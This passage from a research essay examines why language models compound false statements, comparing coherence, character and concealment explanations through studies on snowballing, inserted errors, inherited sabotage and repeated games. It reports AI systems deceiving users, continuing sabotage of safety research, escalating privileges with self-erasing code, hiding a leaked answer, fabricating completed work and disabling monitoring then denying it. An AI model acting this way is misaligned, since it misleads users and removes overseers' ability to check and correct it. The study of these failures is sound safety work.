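Because honest speakers sometimes make false statements, one falsehood is only weak evidence of a cautious liar. Suppose the honest error rate is again 2% and the liar tells the truth 95% of the time. Nardo is right that such a liar is hard to rule out, since each true statement multiplies the odds of the liar by 0.95 / 0.98, or about 0.97, and it takes about 30 of them to cancel one falsehood. But one falsehood multiplies the odds by only 0.05 / 0.02 = 2.5, which raises the probability of the liar from 1% to about 2.5%. Five falsehoods in a row would raise it only to about 50%, and inferring a speaker who lies in 5% of statements has little effect on the model's next answer anyway.

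The asymmetry is real, but the caution that hides a liar also makes each of the liar's falsehoods weaker evidence. The exception is a falsehood that honest speakers almost never produce. If an honest speaker would make a certain false statement only once in 10,000 turns, and the cautious liar once in 20, then one instance raises the probability that the speaker is the liar from 1% to about 83%.

The collapse is permanent only if the liar also never goes back to telling the truth. If a normal turn in the two-state chain has a 1% chance of leading to a bad one, and a bad turn has a 10% chance of leading to a normal one, the long-run share of bad turns is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.10), or about 9%. A single falsehood makes every later turn bad only if honest speakers never err, so that the falsehood rules out honesty for good, and the liar never reverts.

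One commenter on Nardo's essay found a more basic problem. Suppose that the luigi always writes "A", that the waluigi writes "A" or "B" with equal probability, and that the two are equally likely at the start. Each "A" doubles the odds of the luigi, which makes a later "B" less likely. Even in an endless conversation, the chance that a "B" ever appears is only 50%. More generally, if a model updates correctly on text that it samples from its own predictions, the average probability of a liar stays where it started. If that probability starts at 1%, about 1% of conversations end up with a liar.

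Another commenter partly defended the argument on the grounds that a model can use only a limited amount of text. If it can use only the last ten turns, the probability of the waluigi can't fall below 1 in 1,025, so a "B" must come up eventually. If the waluigi then writes nothing but "B", the model is stuck. But at that minimum probability, a "B" takes about 2,000 turns on average to appear, and the example again assumes a waluigi that never reverts. In the discussion, Nardo accepted that the collapse isn't inevitable and that a model could get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever.

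### An early test with wrong answers

In 2023, a reader of Nardo's essay tested the idea on gpt-3.5-turbo, an early ChatGPT model, after publishing the hypotheses and the planned analysis. The model had to complete a simple statement with one of two words, such as "red" or "blue" for the color of apples. Before the final question, the experimenter inserted zero to ten other questions, each with a wrong answer presented as the assistant's. The experimenter used ten versions of the system prompt, the instructions that come before a conversation, and ran 100 conversations for each combination of version and number of wrong answers from one to ten.

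With seven of the ten prompts, one earlier wrong answer made no significant difference. It took at least three to push the model's own rate of wrong answers above 10%. The rate then rose by roughly seven percentage points with each additional earlier wrong answer, reaching about 70% after ten. These seven prompts included a blank one, one saying that the assistant always answers correctly, and four that described it as an intelligent AI with an IQ between 100 and 1,000. The results gave no significant support to Nardo's suggestion that extravagant praise backfires because a character with an absurdly high IQ probably comes from bad fiction.

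Two prompts led to a much faster rise, and the rate of wrong answers passed 90% after four. One told the model to be as accurate as it had been in its previous answer. The other told it to choose, before answering anything, between a "Luigi" who is always right and a "Waluigi" who is always wrong. Both are *continuation cues*, meaning that they present the earlier answers as behaviour to carry on. (The tenth prompt simply told the model to answer incorrectly, which it did more than 95% of the time from the start.)

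Without such a cue, the results show a gradual rise in wrong answers rather than a sudden collapse. The rate rose from about 10% after three wrong answers to 70% after ten, so each one multiplied the odds of another by only about 1.5. By the Bayesian calculation, a single wrong answer should have had a drastic effect, because an honest speaker practically never calls an apple blue. In the invented example above, the first falsehood multiplied the odds of another by about five.

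The gradual rise also isn't clear evidence that the model inferred a dishonest speaker. All the questions had the same format, so the model may have picked up a rule such as "choose the wrong word" that wouldn't affect its answers on other topics. The experimenter wrote all the earlier wrong answers and measured only one new answer per conversation, so the experiment couldn't show a cascade, in which a model's own errors accumulate and raise the rate of later ones (*carryover*). gpt-3.5-turbo is also far weaker than current models, so the exact percentages are now mostly of historical interest.

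### How the evidence adds up

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of build-up directly in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, whether a given statement was something the assistant would say. The questions came in five sets of 1,000, each matched to a persona, such as a psychopath, a narcissist or someone who believes that life has no meaning. The researchers filled the conversation with up to 128 questions answered as the persona would answer them, and measured how likely the model was to answer the next question in the same way.

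Half of the questions had "Yes" as the persona's answer and half had "No", so a general preference for either word couldn't produce the effect. (The snowballing experiments on GPT-4 lacked a control of this kind.) The model's answers changed slowly at first, then quickly, and then levelled off. Bigelow and colleagues describe this S-shaped curve with Bayes' rule in logarithms. In simplified notation, with N for the number of examples,

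log [P(persona) / P(not persona)] = b + g × N^(1−α)

Here b is the log odds before any examples and g is the strength of the evidence. The number α, between 0 and 1, makes each further example count for less than the one before. If the examples were independent and the model used them fully, α would be zero.

The effect of one example depends heavily on how probable the persona already was. With invented values of b = −5, g = 1 and α = 0.5, the probability of the persona is 0.7% with no examples, 1.8% with one, 12% with nine, 50% with 25 and 88% with 49. If b is −1 instead, because something else in the prompt already suggests the persona, one example raises the probability from 27% to 50%. A single deceptive statement might therefore have a large effect in a conversation whose instructions already hint at a dishonest assistant, but almost none in an ordinary chat.

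Bigelow and colleagues tested the role of the starting point by steering the model, which means adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity to push it towards or away from a persona. In their equation, steering changes b. With stronger steering towards the persona, the steep part of the curve came after fewer examples. They also fitted the equation without some steering strengths and used it to predict the model's answers at those strengths. The correlation between predicted and actual probabilities averaged 0.98.

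This is good evidence that examples in a conversation add up in a regular, roughly Bayesian way. It is less clear that they add up to a belief about the speaker. Bigelow and colleagues also applied their approach to a task with no persona, in which the model had to learn swapped labels for positive, neutral and negative sentences. The persona tests drew the examples and the final question from the same set, so they don't show whether a model that has answered like a narcissist would go on to lie about medicine.

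### Should a model learn from its own words?

The character view assumes that a model treats its own statements as evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) argues that doing so is a mistake, and that models trained by imitation will naturally make it.

In a simple example, one box contains a prize and another contains a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that learns from recordings of the expert correctly concludes that whichever box the expert opens contains the prize. But if the model has to choose without knowing where the prize is, and picks box 1 by chance, it treats the choice as if the expert had made it. It becomes certain that the prize is in box 1, although the probability is still 50%.

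Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. An action reveals a fact only if someone who knew the fact chose the action, and here nobody did. With θ for the unknown fact, a for the action and o for what the agent observes afterwards, they compare two ways of updating (∝ means "is proportional to"):

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

The notation do(a) marks a as the agent's own action. The second line omits the factor P(a | θ), so the agent learns from the results of its action but not from the action itself.

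They illustrate the difference with five simulated slot machines, one of which pays out more often than the rest. An agent imitated an expert who usually played the best machine. When the agent treated its own choices as evidence, it settled on a wrong machine in two of three runs. In one of them, it played the same machine in 19 of 20 rounds, although that machine paid out only five times. With the second formula, it ended up playing mostly the best machine in all three runs. These few runs are only an illustration of how an accidental first choice can turn into a habit.

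For a lapse, the unknown θ could be a fact about the world, such as whether the tests ran. Programmers who write that all tests passed have usually run them, so a model that treats its own sentence like a programmer's may proceed as if the tests had run. It would then repeat and elaborate on the claim, as the coherence view also predicts.

The model could also be uncertain about what kind of speaker produced the text. Suppose a model samples an unlikely word by chance and the sentence turns out false. That accident isn't evidence of a hidden liar. In the earlier calculation, the probability of a liar would stay at 1% if the model treated the sentence as its own action, but it rises to 20% if the model treats the sentence as the work of an unknown author. The person asking about ibuprofen then gets a worse answer, even if one could argue that the model isn't wrong about anything because, as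 in twenty questions, there is no fact about the speaker until the text settles it.

Ortega and colleagues expect the two formulas to give similar results when the observations reveal a lot about θ. In the coding example, the transcript shows an edit and no test run, which should help a capable model infer that its claim was false. But the user's messages contain hardly any information about whether the assistant is honest, so little in the conversation would correct a wrong inference about the speaker.

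As a remedy, Ortega and colleagues propose letting the model act during training and then showing it what an expert would have done next in the same position. Zhang and colleagues similarly suggest training on mistakes followed by corrections. Developers now also train assistants on ratings of their own replies, which may teach them to give their earlier words less weight, but Ortega and colleagues' argument doesn't establish how large this effect is.

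Their distinction also matters for experiments with prefilled turns. An ideal agent would learn nothing about its own character from a falsehood it produced by chance, but it might reasonably learn something from one that somebody else put in its turn, because text from outside may indicate what sort of conversation this is. A model that can't tell inserted text from its own will update in the same way on both, so an inserted falsehood is a fair substitute for one the model produced itself, at least for studying what it infers about the speaker.

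## Third view: the model conceals because disclosure would cost it something

In the invented coding example, the assistant has falsely claimed to have run the tests, and the user now asks to see the output. If the assistant admits the truth, the user will probably reject the work. According to the concealment view, the assistant lies again to avoid that rejection. It made the first false claim to get the user to accept the fix, and an agent that still has that aim will keep up the lie.

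This view requires only that the model's output depend on the likely consequences, so that it lies when a lie would help and otherwise tells the truth. The model doesn't have to be conscious or feel afraid.

### When a lie pays

Let A be the cost of admitting the truth, C the extra cost if the listener sees through a further lie, and p the chance that the listener believes it. Let h be the weight that training has given to honesty for its own sake. An agent that denies its lapse pays A + C if the listener doesn't believe it, and h in any case. Denial is therefore the better choice when

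(1 − p) × (A + C) + h < A

or, rearranged, when

p > (C + h) / (A + C)

With invented values of A = 10, C = 5 and h = 4, the agent does better by denying if its chance of success is above 60%. If the stakes rise to A = 20, a chance above 36% is enough. If A is only 3, the required chance would be above 100%, so the agent always admits the truth.

On this view, one lapse can lead to further lies even if the assistant's character doesn't change. Once the assistant has made up test output, it would have to admit to that as well as to skipping the tests. That raises A, so the next lie is worthwhile even with a lower chance of success.

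The view makes three main predictions:

- Denials become more common as the stakes rise and as the listener becomes more likely to believe them. A user who already has the test log should get the truth.
- Private reasoning differs from public statements, since the model has to take the truth into account in order to hide it.
- The lie stops when it no longer helps, for example because the user has decided to rewrite the program anyway.

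Telling the truth about ibuprofen and warfarin has no downside for the assistant, so the concealment view, like the coherence view, gives no reason to expect a false answer. The two views lead to different predictions about innocent mistakes. A model that only keeps its text coherent should defend a careless error as readily as a lie, while a model that conceals should defend the error only when admitting it would put the model at a disadvantage.

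### The simulated trader

In the best-known early test, from 2023, Scheurer and colleagues had a language model manage a simulated stock portfolio, gave it an inside tip, and then had it report to a manager. The model sometimes traded on the tip and hid this from the manager. Models have changed so much that the original rates of this behavior are mostly of historical interest, but researchers still use the set-up.

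In this setting, *When Agents Collude* (2026) separately measures whether the agent trades on the tip, files a false report, and persists in the lie under questioning. No prompt tells the agent to use the tip, hide it or deceive anyone. Five versions of the scenario keep the trade and the questions the same and change only the surrounding pressure. One adds strong organisational pressure and a threat to the agent itself. Others make enforcement look more or less likely. In another, the agent first refuses out of fear of enforcement and then gets the same opportunity again.

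This design bears on the first prediction, but a higher risk of enforcement may also change which runs contain a trade, and only those runs contain something to hide. If the agents that trade despite a high risk are also the most likely to lie, comparing reports across risk levels would mix the effect of risk on lying with its effect on which agents trade.

Shkolnikov's version avoids this by keeping the trade fixed and changing only what the manager knows. The models leaned more towards denial when the manager was uninformed, which the concealment view predicts and the coherence view doesn't. But this effect depended more on the wording of the question than a stable policy of concealment should.

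### Sabotage inherited from another model

In April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, which covers four Claude models in simulated work at AI companies. In each of the 297 scenarios, the model carries out a whole research task without human help. The scenarios vary the purpose of the research, the method, and whether the work threatens the tested model's continued operation. According to an earlier account of the method, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), this threat depends on whether the research is meant to change, improve or monitor the tested model itself or a different one.

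In the first part of the evaluation, the models started each task from scratch, and none of them sabotaged the research. The automated graders flagged a few runs, but human reviewers judged these to be grading mistakes.

In the second part, the tested model starts partway through a sabotaged task. A separate model first generates a realistic record of an agent sabotaging its task, including the agent's reasoning and actions. The researchers cut this record at various points and give everything before the cut to the tested model as its own task history. They then check whether the model, continuing from there, points out and corrects the earlier problems or takes further steps to carry on the sabotage, which they call active continuation.

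They also compare the model's private reasoning with what it tells the user. A discrepancy means the model reasons about sabotage but presents its work as benign. The discrepancy rates below cover only cases where the inherited history contained reasoning about sabotage and the model actively continued it.

| Model | Actively continued the sabotage | Reasoning and output diverged |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7% | 65% |
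| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (pre-release) | 0% | – |

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and safety, adds that an earlier version of the model continued the sabotage in 12% of cases. The 65% figure seems to come from that earlier version. If the discrepancy rates held for all continued cases, Mythos Preview would have covertly continued the sabotage in between 5% and 8% of all runs, compared with about 0.3% for Sonnet 4.6 and 0.15% for Opus 4.6. The gap between Mythos Preview and the other two models is therefore far wider for covert sabotage than for sabotage overall.

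The 7% doesn't include every way of hiding the sabotage from the user. A model that did the rest of the task properly but never mentioned the earlier sabotage would not have actively continued it, even though its silence would also keep the earlier deception hidden.

### What the 65% can show

The discrepancy matches the second prediction. A model that was only confused about its task would have no reason to describe the work one way in private and another way to the user. The other two Claude models rarely did this, so a history of sabotage isn't enough by itself to make a model hide it.

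But the tested model never chose to sabotage anything. If it has an aim that disclosure would defeat, it must have adopted that aim from the transcript. Unlike the concealment view, the character view explains how this happens, because the transcript is strong evidence of an agent that wants to sabotage research, and such an agent would hide its work. The two views may therefore describe successive steps, in which the model infers an aim from the transcript and then conceals whatever would defeat it.

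The coherence view could also explain the discrepancy between a model's private reasoning and its public output. In a realistic record of sabotage, the agent presumably reasons about sabotage in private and makes its work look normal in public. A model that continues both parts of this pattern would produce the discrepancy without weighing the consequences of disclosure, and a more capable model may just be better at continuing the pattern. UK AISI is uncertain what causes the effect and calls for further investigation.

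A sharper test would keep the sabotaged history fixed and vary what the model stands to lose by disclosing it. The scenarios already vary one suitable factor, whether the research threatens to change the tested model itself. If models hid inherited sabotage more often under that threat, the result would support the concealment view, because a model that only continued a pattern should hide it equally often with or without the threat.

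UK AISI also cautions that deployed models may never face such a history, because some model would have to start the sabotage. The results matter most when one model takes over work that another began. A model that continues sabotage may be more likely to start it in a setting the tests don't cover, but the Institute considers that link unclear.

Another problem with tests of this kind is that models may recognise them. When asked to tell real deployment records from tasks recreated with the software behind the continuation test, Mythos Preview was right 74% of the time, Opus 4.6 80% and Sonnet 4.6 68%. They rarely raised the possibility of a test unasked, and Mythos Preview did so in only 2.2% of continuation runs. A model might still act on a suspicion that it never writes down. Some models also disown turns that someone else inserted, and would then have less of their own conduct to hide.

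Anthropic was disappointed that Mythos Preview was more susceptible to this kind of inserted history, but considers it a fairly narrow weakness in a model that improved in most other respects.

### Later models

The problem persisted in the next large model. In Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Mythos 5, UK AISI calls the model's increased rate of continuing sabotage noteworthy. The Institute describes three ways a deployed model could, on its own, get into a position to continue sabotage. It might start a task without understanding what the user wants and find out later. A small misaligned action might escalate into a larger one. Or a specific context might change the model's persona, as the character view would suggest.

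One of Anthropic's tests measures how badly a model behaves after a tester inserts harmful turns written as if the model had said them. Mythos 5 scored about the same as Sonnet 4.6 and worse than Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. Anthropic also reports that Sonnet 5 was slightly more susceptible to inserted text than Sonnet 4.6. These measures cover harmful behaviour in general, so they don't show whether the newer models also conceal more.

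The series of independent results has a gap after that. In September, Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had declined to let UK AISI test Mythos 5.1 before its release.

### Cover-ups that nobody inserted

Two incidents from Anthropic's internal coding sessions are closer to natural lapses. Both involve earlier versions of Mythos Preview, and Anthropic hasn't seen this behaviour in the final version.

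In the first case, the model lacked permission to edit certain files. It found a way to run code with privileges it wasn't supposed to have, by putting the code in a configuration file, and it designed the code to disable itself afterwards. It wrote in a comment that this would keep later file comparisons clean. That technical reason is plausible and would be hard to reject from the transcript alone.

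Anthropic therefore looked at the model's internal activity. Its researchers had identified *features*, patterns in that activity that correspond to concepts. Features related to strategic manipulation were active while the model ran the clean-up. Anthropic also used a tool that translates internal activity into short English descriptions, and it labelled the step as a clean-up to avoid detection.

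The second incident is more useful for comparing the three views because it began with an accident. The model's instructions put some database records off limits, and those records held the number it was supposed to work out. During some unrelated debugging, it wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. No worrying features were active when it wrote the search, but features related to cheating and privileged information became strongly active once it saw the answer. The model submitted the leaked number without disclosing the leak. It also widened the margin of error around the number, reasoning that the range should look "tight but not implausibly tight".

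The coherence view can't easily explain this. The model had not yet made a false statement to stay consistent with, and a sentence such as "my search accidentally returned the answer" would have followed naturally. But disclosure would have meant giving up the answer, and the wider margin only makes sense as a way of lowering suspicion.

These are still only two incidents, and Anthropic chose them because they were striking. The English descriptions come from a tool that can be wrong, and a feature related to manipulation might be active because the model represents the idea of manipulation, whether or not it is acting on it. (Detectors that researchers train specifically to recognise lies face a similar problem.)

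Another result in the same document suggests that concealment doesn't come mainly from the training that makes a model pursue tasks. Anthropic took transcripts in which a finished model had misbehaved and cut each one just before the bad action. It then had two versions of Mythos Preview continue them, the final version and one trained only to predict text. The final version cheated on tasks and took overeager actions more often, but it deceived and concealed modestly less often. If models learned to conceal mainly by being trained to succeed at tasks, we would expect the final version to conceal more. The comparison is imperfect because the transcripts may already have contained subtle signs of misbehaviour that the text-prediction version continued.

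Mythos 5 does not always conceal what it has done. In one session it added a self-removing block of code that would give it access to a folder, much like the trick in the first incident, but described the block in its final message to the user. According to Anthropic, in rare tests where the model suspected fraud and reported it to outside authorities without permission, it tended not to cover this up and was usually honest when questioned. The reporting cases are weaker evidence against this view than they seem, because an admission can't stop an email that has already been sent.

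### Plans and promises in repeated games

A study of promises is also relevant to the second and third predictions. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five models play six games from economics for ten rounds each. In every round, each model wrote a private plan, made a non-binding announcement to the others of what it would do, and then made its real choice.

In the Diner's Dilemma, for instance, five players split a restaurant bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive dish. Each player scores 3 points if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. A single player does best by ordering the expensive dish while the others pay for most of it, which gives each player a reason to announce "cheap" and order "expensive".

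Shi and colleagues call a broken announcement premeditated if it already differed from the model's private plan and the final choice followed that plan. In the conditions with the most broken announcements, more than 90% were premeditated. The exception was GPT-5.2 in the Volunteer's Dilemma, a game in which everybody loses unless one player makes a sacrifice. Only 4.5% were premeditated there, and the model mostly changed course at the last stage.

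How often models broke their word depended heavily on the game. When all five players were the same model, the rates ranged as follows:

| Model | Lowest rate of broken announcements | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

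In Weakest Link, every player's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, so players have less to gain by misleading each other. Deception rates that change this much with the payoffs are hard to explain by a fixed dishonest character.

The coherence view could also explain the premeditation result, which weakens it as evidence. The first-stage prompt asks each model separately what it plans to do and what it will say in public, which already suggests that the two could differ. Later prompts repeat the model's private plan. When the final choice matches the plan, the plan may have caused the choice, or the model may have continued a text that already stated the choice. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a written plan may not reflect the computation behind the choice.

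The changes over the ten rounds give a better test of whether lies stop when they no longer help. One Claude and four GPT players in the Diner's Dilemma began by announcing "cheap" and ordering "expensive" in about 90% of cases. By the fourth round, both models kept ordering "expensive" but announced it truthfully, presumably because nobody believed the lie any longer.

Other results don't fit this view. Five GPT-5.2 players broke their word 90% to 100% of the time in every round of the same game, although they trusted one another very little and scored only 2 points, which honest players would have got by ordering the expensive dish. Five Llama players announced "expensive" and ordered "cheap". They scored almost the full 3 points, but none of them had an obvious reason to make the false announcement.

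The study also provides limited evidence about how a broken promise affects what a model does next, because the planning prompt carries over each model's assessment of the other players between rounds but not a record of its own broken promises.

### The laptop that o3 didn't have

The best-known case of a model defending its own falsehoods is OpenAI's reasoning model o3. In April 2025 the research organisation Transluce reported that o3 claimed to have run code on its own laptop, although it had no laptop. When users questioned such claims, o3 invented more details to defend them. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, collected further complaints in *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, including a user's report that o3 tried to slip made-up information into email drafts.

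On the concealment view, o3 failed to do something the user wanted, claimed to have done it, and defended the claim because the user would otherwise have rejected the answer. o3 clearly stood to gain from being believed, at least when its claims were about code.

Others think that o3 was improvising. The text says very little about the assistant that the model has to portray, so the model fills the gaps with what a human in that position would say. Human programmers, for example, run code on their laptops. The strongest examples are claims that bring no benefit. When o3 told a user that it had spent a weekend reading a document, the user could see that the reply had taken seconds and had no reason to prefer a slower reader. In the formula, p and A were both close to zero, so an agent that weighed the consequences would have told the truth.

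The improvisation account can also explain the new details, because OpenAI's interface dropped earlier models' private reasoning after each turn. If a user later asked o3 how it got a result, the model had no record of making anything up, and the most natural continuation was to describe the laptop.

A good reply to the argument from pointless lies is that a claim can have been useful in training even if it is useless in the current conversation. If automated graders gave higher marks to answers that sounded thorough, and couldn't check whether the work had been done, training would make claims of thorough work more likely everywhere, including where nobody would believe them. This explanation still ties the falsehoods to reward, but it gives up much of the concealment view. A trained habit doesn't depend on what the present listener knows, so we would no longer expect the model to stop lying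 when the lie stops helping.

Private reasoning can help distinguish improvisation from deliberate deception. Halstead and Westover gave o3-mini, a smaller relative of o3, code and told it to carry out the algorithm exactly as written and report the result. The model sometimes claimed success on requests like this, which were beyond its abilities, and its private reasoning frequently showed that the deception was intentional. Halstead and Westover suggest that the behaviour may result from OpenAI's method of training models to reason about written rules before they answer, but they also set out rival hypotheses.

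### An agent that denied what it did

In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its coding agents had weakened the company's internal safety monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that the agents had taken routine instructions as permission, and that one of them then falsely denied what it had done. Reuters' *OpenAI Says Its AI Agents Weakened Internal Monitoring System* (2026) adds that both occurred during internal coding tasks and that OpenAI didn't rate them among its most severe cases.

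The concealment view is about cases like this one. Nobody inserted the lapse, and an honest answer would probably have led someone to turn the monitoring back on. But the cause is still unknown, as *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (Zorz, 2026) also reports. OpenAI suggested that the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but acknowledged that it had no satisfying explanation. Over-persistence could explain why an agent removed something that stood in its way, but it less clearly explains why the agent would deny this afterwards.

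The denial could also be a mistake. Long-running agents often work from shortened histories, and this agent's history may no longer have included the change to the monitoring. To tell concealment from error, an investigator would need to know what was in the agent's input when it answered, and whether the same agent would have admitted the change to someone who already had the logs.

If models conceal because admission has bad consequences for them, reducing those consequences should lead to more admissions. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method that trains models to report when they have broken instructions or taken unintended shortcuts. In the formula, this training could raise h, or it could lower A if it doesn't punish a model for what it reports. On the coherence view, the method might work because an admission naturally follows a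 request to list one's mistakes. A researcher could separate these explanations by keeping the wording of the request the same and varying only whether the model has reason to expect a penalty.

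## Do earlier errors cause later ones?

The coherence, character and concealment views are possible explanations for why one false statement leads to another. Ordinary mistakes are the simplest way to test whether this happens, because researchers can mark a sum or a date as wrong without deciding whether the model meant to mislead anyone. In snowballing, the model makes false claims that support an earlier one. It is less obvious that a wrong answer should also make the model more likely to get the next, separate question wrong.

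*Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* describes a real conversation in which a user asked for code that used UMAP, a data analysis method, and a few turns later wrote "use t-SNE instead". With its earlier reply in the input, the model copied a setting from the UMAP code into the new code, which introduced a bug. It wrote correct code when that reply was removed.

### Why a run of errors proves little

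If a model gives five wrong answers in a row, the first may have caused the rest. But hard questions tend to come in clusters, since a user who asks one obscure question about medieval law will probably ask another. Models also become less accurate as their input gets longer, whatever it contains. Either could produce a run of errors even if earlier answers had no effect on later ones.

Reading the transcript afterwards doesn't settle the matter. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, argue that a label assigned to a finished transcript can't separate a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. They want researchers to return to the same point in a task, change only the suspected cause in the history, and let the same model continue. They list four kinds of change:

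- correcting the errors in the earlier turns, which gives a "healed" history
- inserting an error where there was none
- replacing earlier turns with harmless text of the same length, to rule out length as the cause
- keeping the words the same but attributing them to someone else, such as the user, to see whether it matters that the model seems to have written them

The cleanest test of this kind changes a single token. Armstrong (2026), in *Written Once, Read Differently*, gave 22 open-weight models pairs of yes/no questions about the same thing, such as "Is chess a sport?" and "Is chess physically demanding?", and wrote either "Yes" or "No" as the model's answer to the first. With ℓ for the log odds of "Yes" on the second question, the effect of the first answer is

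κ = ℓ(second question | first answer "Yes") − ℓ(second question | first answer "No")

The two conversations differ by only one word, so any difference in the answers must come from that word. On average, changing it shifted the probability of "Yes" on the second question by 6 to 22 percentage points in 21 of the models, and by 71 points in a very small one.

The direction of the change varied a lot. In one version of Qwen3-4B, the first answer shifted the second in the same direction in 12% of pairs when the prompt described the model as a survey respondent, but in 81% when it described the model as a helpful assistant. A model's earlier answers clearly affect its later ones, but these questions were mostly matters of opinion, where a shift in the opposite direction can be sensible. For example, someone who says that chess is a sport may be less willing to call it mainly a hobby. To test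 whether errors cause later errors, researchers need questions with right answers.

### A running sum with planted mistakes

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used a task that is almost trivial at each step. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a whole number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In every turn the user names a word, and the model has to add its number to a running total and reply with the new total only:

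Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + D[wordₜ]

All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But by turn 15, even Qwen3-32B, the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in the main comparison, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs.

That alone isn't evidence that earlier errors cause later ones. Even a model that gets each step right 99% of the time, whatever came before, has a better than even chance of making a mistake within 69 steps. Sinha and colleagues therefore also measured *turn accuracy*, which counts a reply as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. If the true total is 50, the model has written 57, and the next word is worth 8, the reply "65" counts as correct. Turn accuracy should stay flat if each step is independent of the others, but it fell as the conversation went on.

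To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, and chose what share of them would be wrong. They then measured turn accuracy at turn 100. With A for turn accuracy, this splits the total loss into two parts:

A(turn 1) − A(turn 100, errors) = [A(turn 1) − A(turn 100, no errors)] + [A(turn 100, no errors) − A(turn 100, errors)]

The first bracket is the loss from a long conversation with no mistakes. The second is the loss from self-conditioning, because it compares conversations of the same length that differ only in the planted errors.

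The smaller models were less accurate at turn 100 than at turn 1 even with a flawless history, and their accuracy dropped further as the share of planted errors rose. Under this metric, a model that ignored the wrong total and worked out the true one would count as mistaken. This is unlikely to explain the result, because even the largest models tested couldn't reliably add more than about six of these numbers at once without writing out their reasoning.

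A narrow version of the coherence view doesn't predict this. After a wrong total of 57, the reply "65" is both correct and consistent with what came before, so the model doesn't need to make a new mistake to stay consistent. The character view fits better, if the trait the model infers is carelessness. Sinha and colleagues compare the effect to a drift towards a personality that makes errors. A simpler possibility is that the model just picks up the pattern that totals in this conversation don't match the dictionary.

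### Larger models and models that reason

Larger models stayed much more accurate as the number of turns grew. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the largest Qwen3 model, all with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But their accuracy too fell steadily as the share of planted errors rose, and Sinha and colleagues found that self-conditioning increased with model size. This may be partly because a small model that already does badly with a clean history has less accuracy to lose. Still, the increase is consistent with Chakrabarti's finding that one false claim raised the chance of another by more in a larger Qwen3 model than in a small one.

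Sinha and colleagues suggest that self-conditioning and learning from examples in the prompt both happen because the model produces whatever is most likely to follow its input. Larger models are better at this, which helps when the input contains good examples and hurts when it contains the model's own mistakes.

Reasoning privately before each reply kept the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 about the same, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for right answers, may weaken its tendency to continue the text in the most likely way. The software also removes Qwen3's reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons about each turn afresh, and its reasoning did not refer back to its earlier answers. If this removal explains the result, newer commercial models that keep their earlier reasoning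 may be more affected by their earlier errors.

Ordinary models (Gemma 3) still did worse after planted errors even when told to think step by step. This test is hard to build because the researchers had to write the earlier reasoning as well as the earlier answers. If they had changed only the answers, the history would have shown correct reasoning followed by a wrong answer, and the model would have had to make sense of the contradiction.

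Two other remedies gave mixed results. Asking the models to check their previous total before each step helped Gemma 3 at first, but the checks used so much text that the models ran out of room. Keeping only the most recent turns in the input clearly helped. This works for a running sum because the model needs only the last total, but a coding assistant that lost the start of the conversation would be much less useful. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), a later study of the same Qwen3 models, also found that they keep an accurate count over a long conversation when they only have to add one each turn, so the decline depends on the task as well as its length.

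### The same question, asked again

In a running sum, each turn is a new problem. Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026), in *Pigeonholing*, instead had the user ask the same question again after one or more inserted assistant turns with a wrong answer. In another version, the assistant had not answered yet, and the user suggested the wrong answer ("I think the correct answer is …"). They used six sets of multiple-choice questions and drew the wrong answers at random from the available options. Average accuracy in three small open models was as follows:

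| Model | No mistake | One assistant mistake | Five assistant mistakes | One user error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 41.2% | 24.2% | 15.7% | 21.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 58.0% | 48.1% | 37.8% | 28.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 65.1% | 58.8% | 49.3% | 50.0% |

The losses range from 10% of the original accuracy, for Qwen3 after one assistant mistake, to 62%, for Gemma after five. In percentage points, the losses in the table range from 6 to 30, and the largest is for Qwen2.5 after a user error. More mistakes almost always led to lower accuracy. In all three models, one wrong suggestion from the user reduced accuracy more than one wrong answer from the assistant, so the model's own mistakes were not especially damaging here.

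The result was reversed for opinions. Nam and colleagues asked three commercial models about controversial claims, then showed them the opposite of their usual view. The models switched sides in 28% of replies when the opposing view appeared as their own earlier answer, and in 18% when it came from the user.

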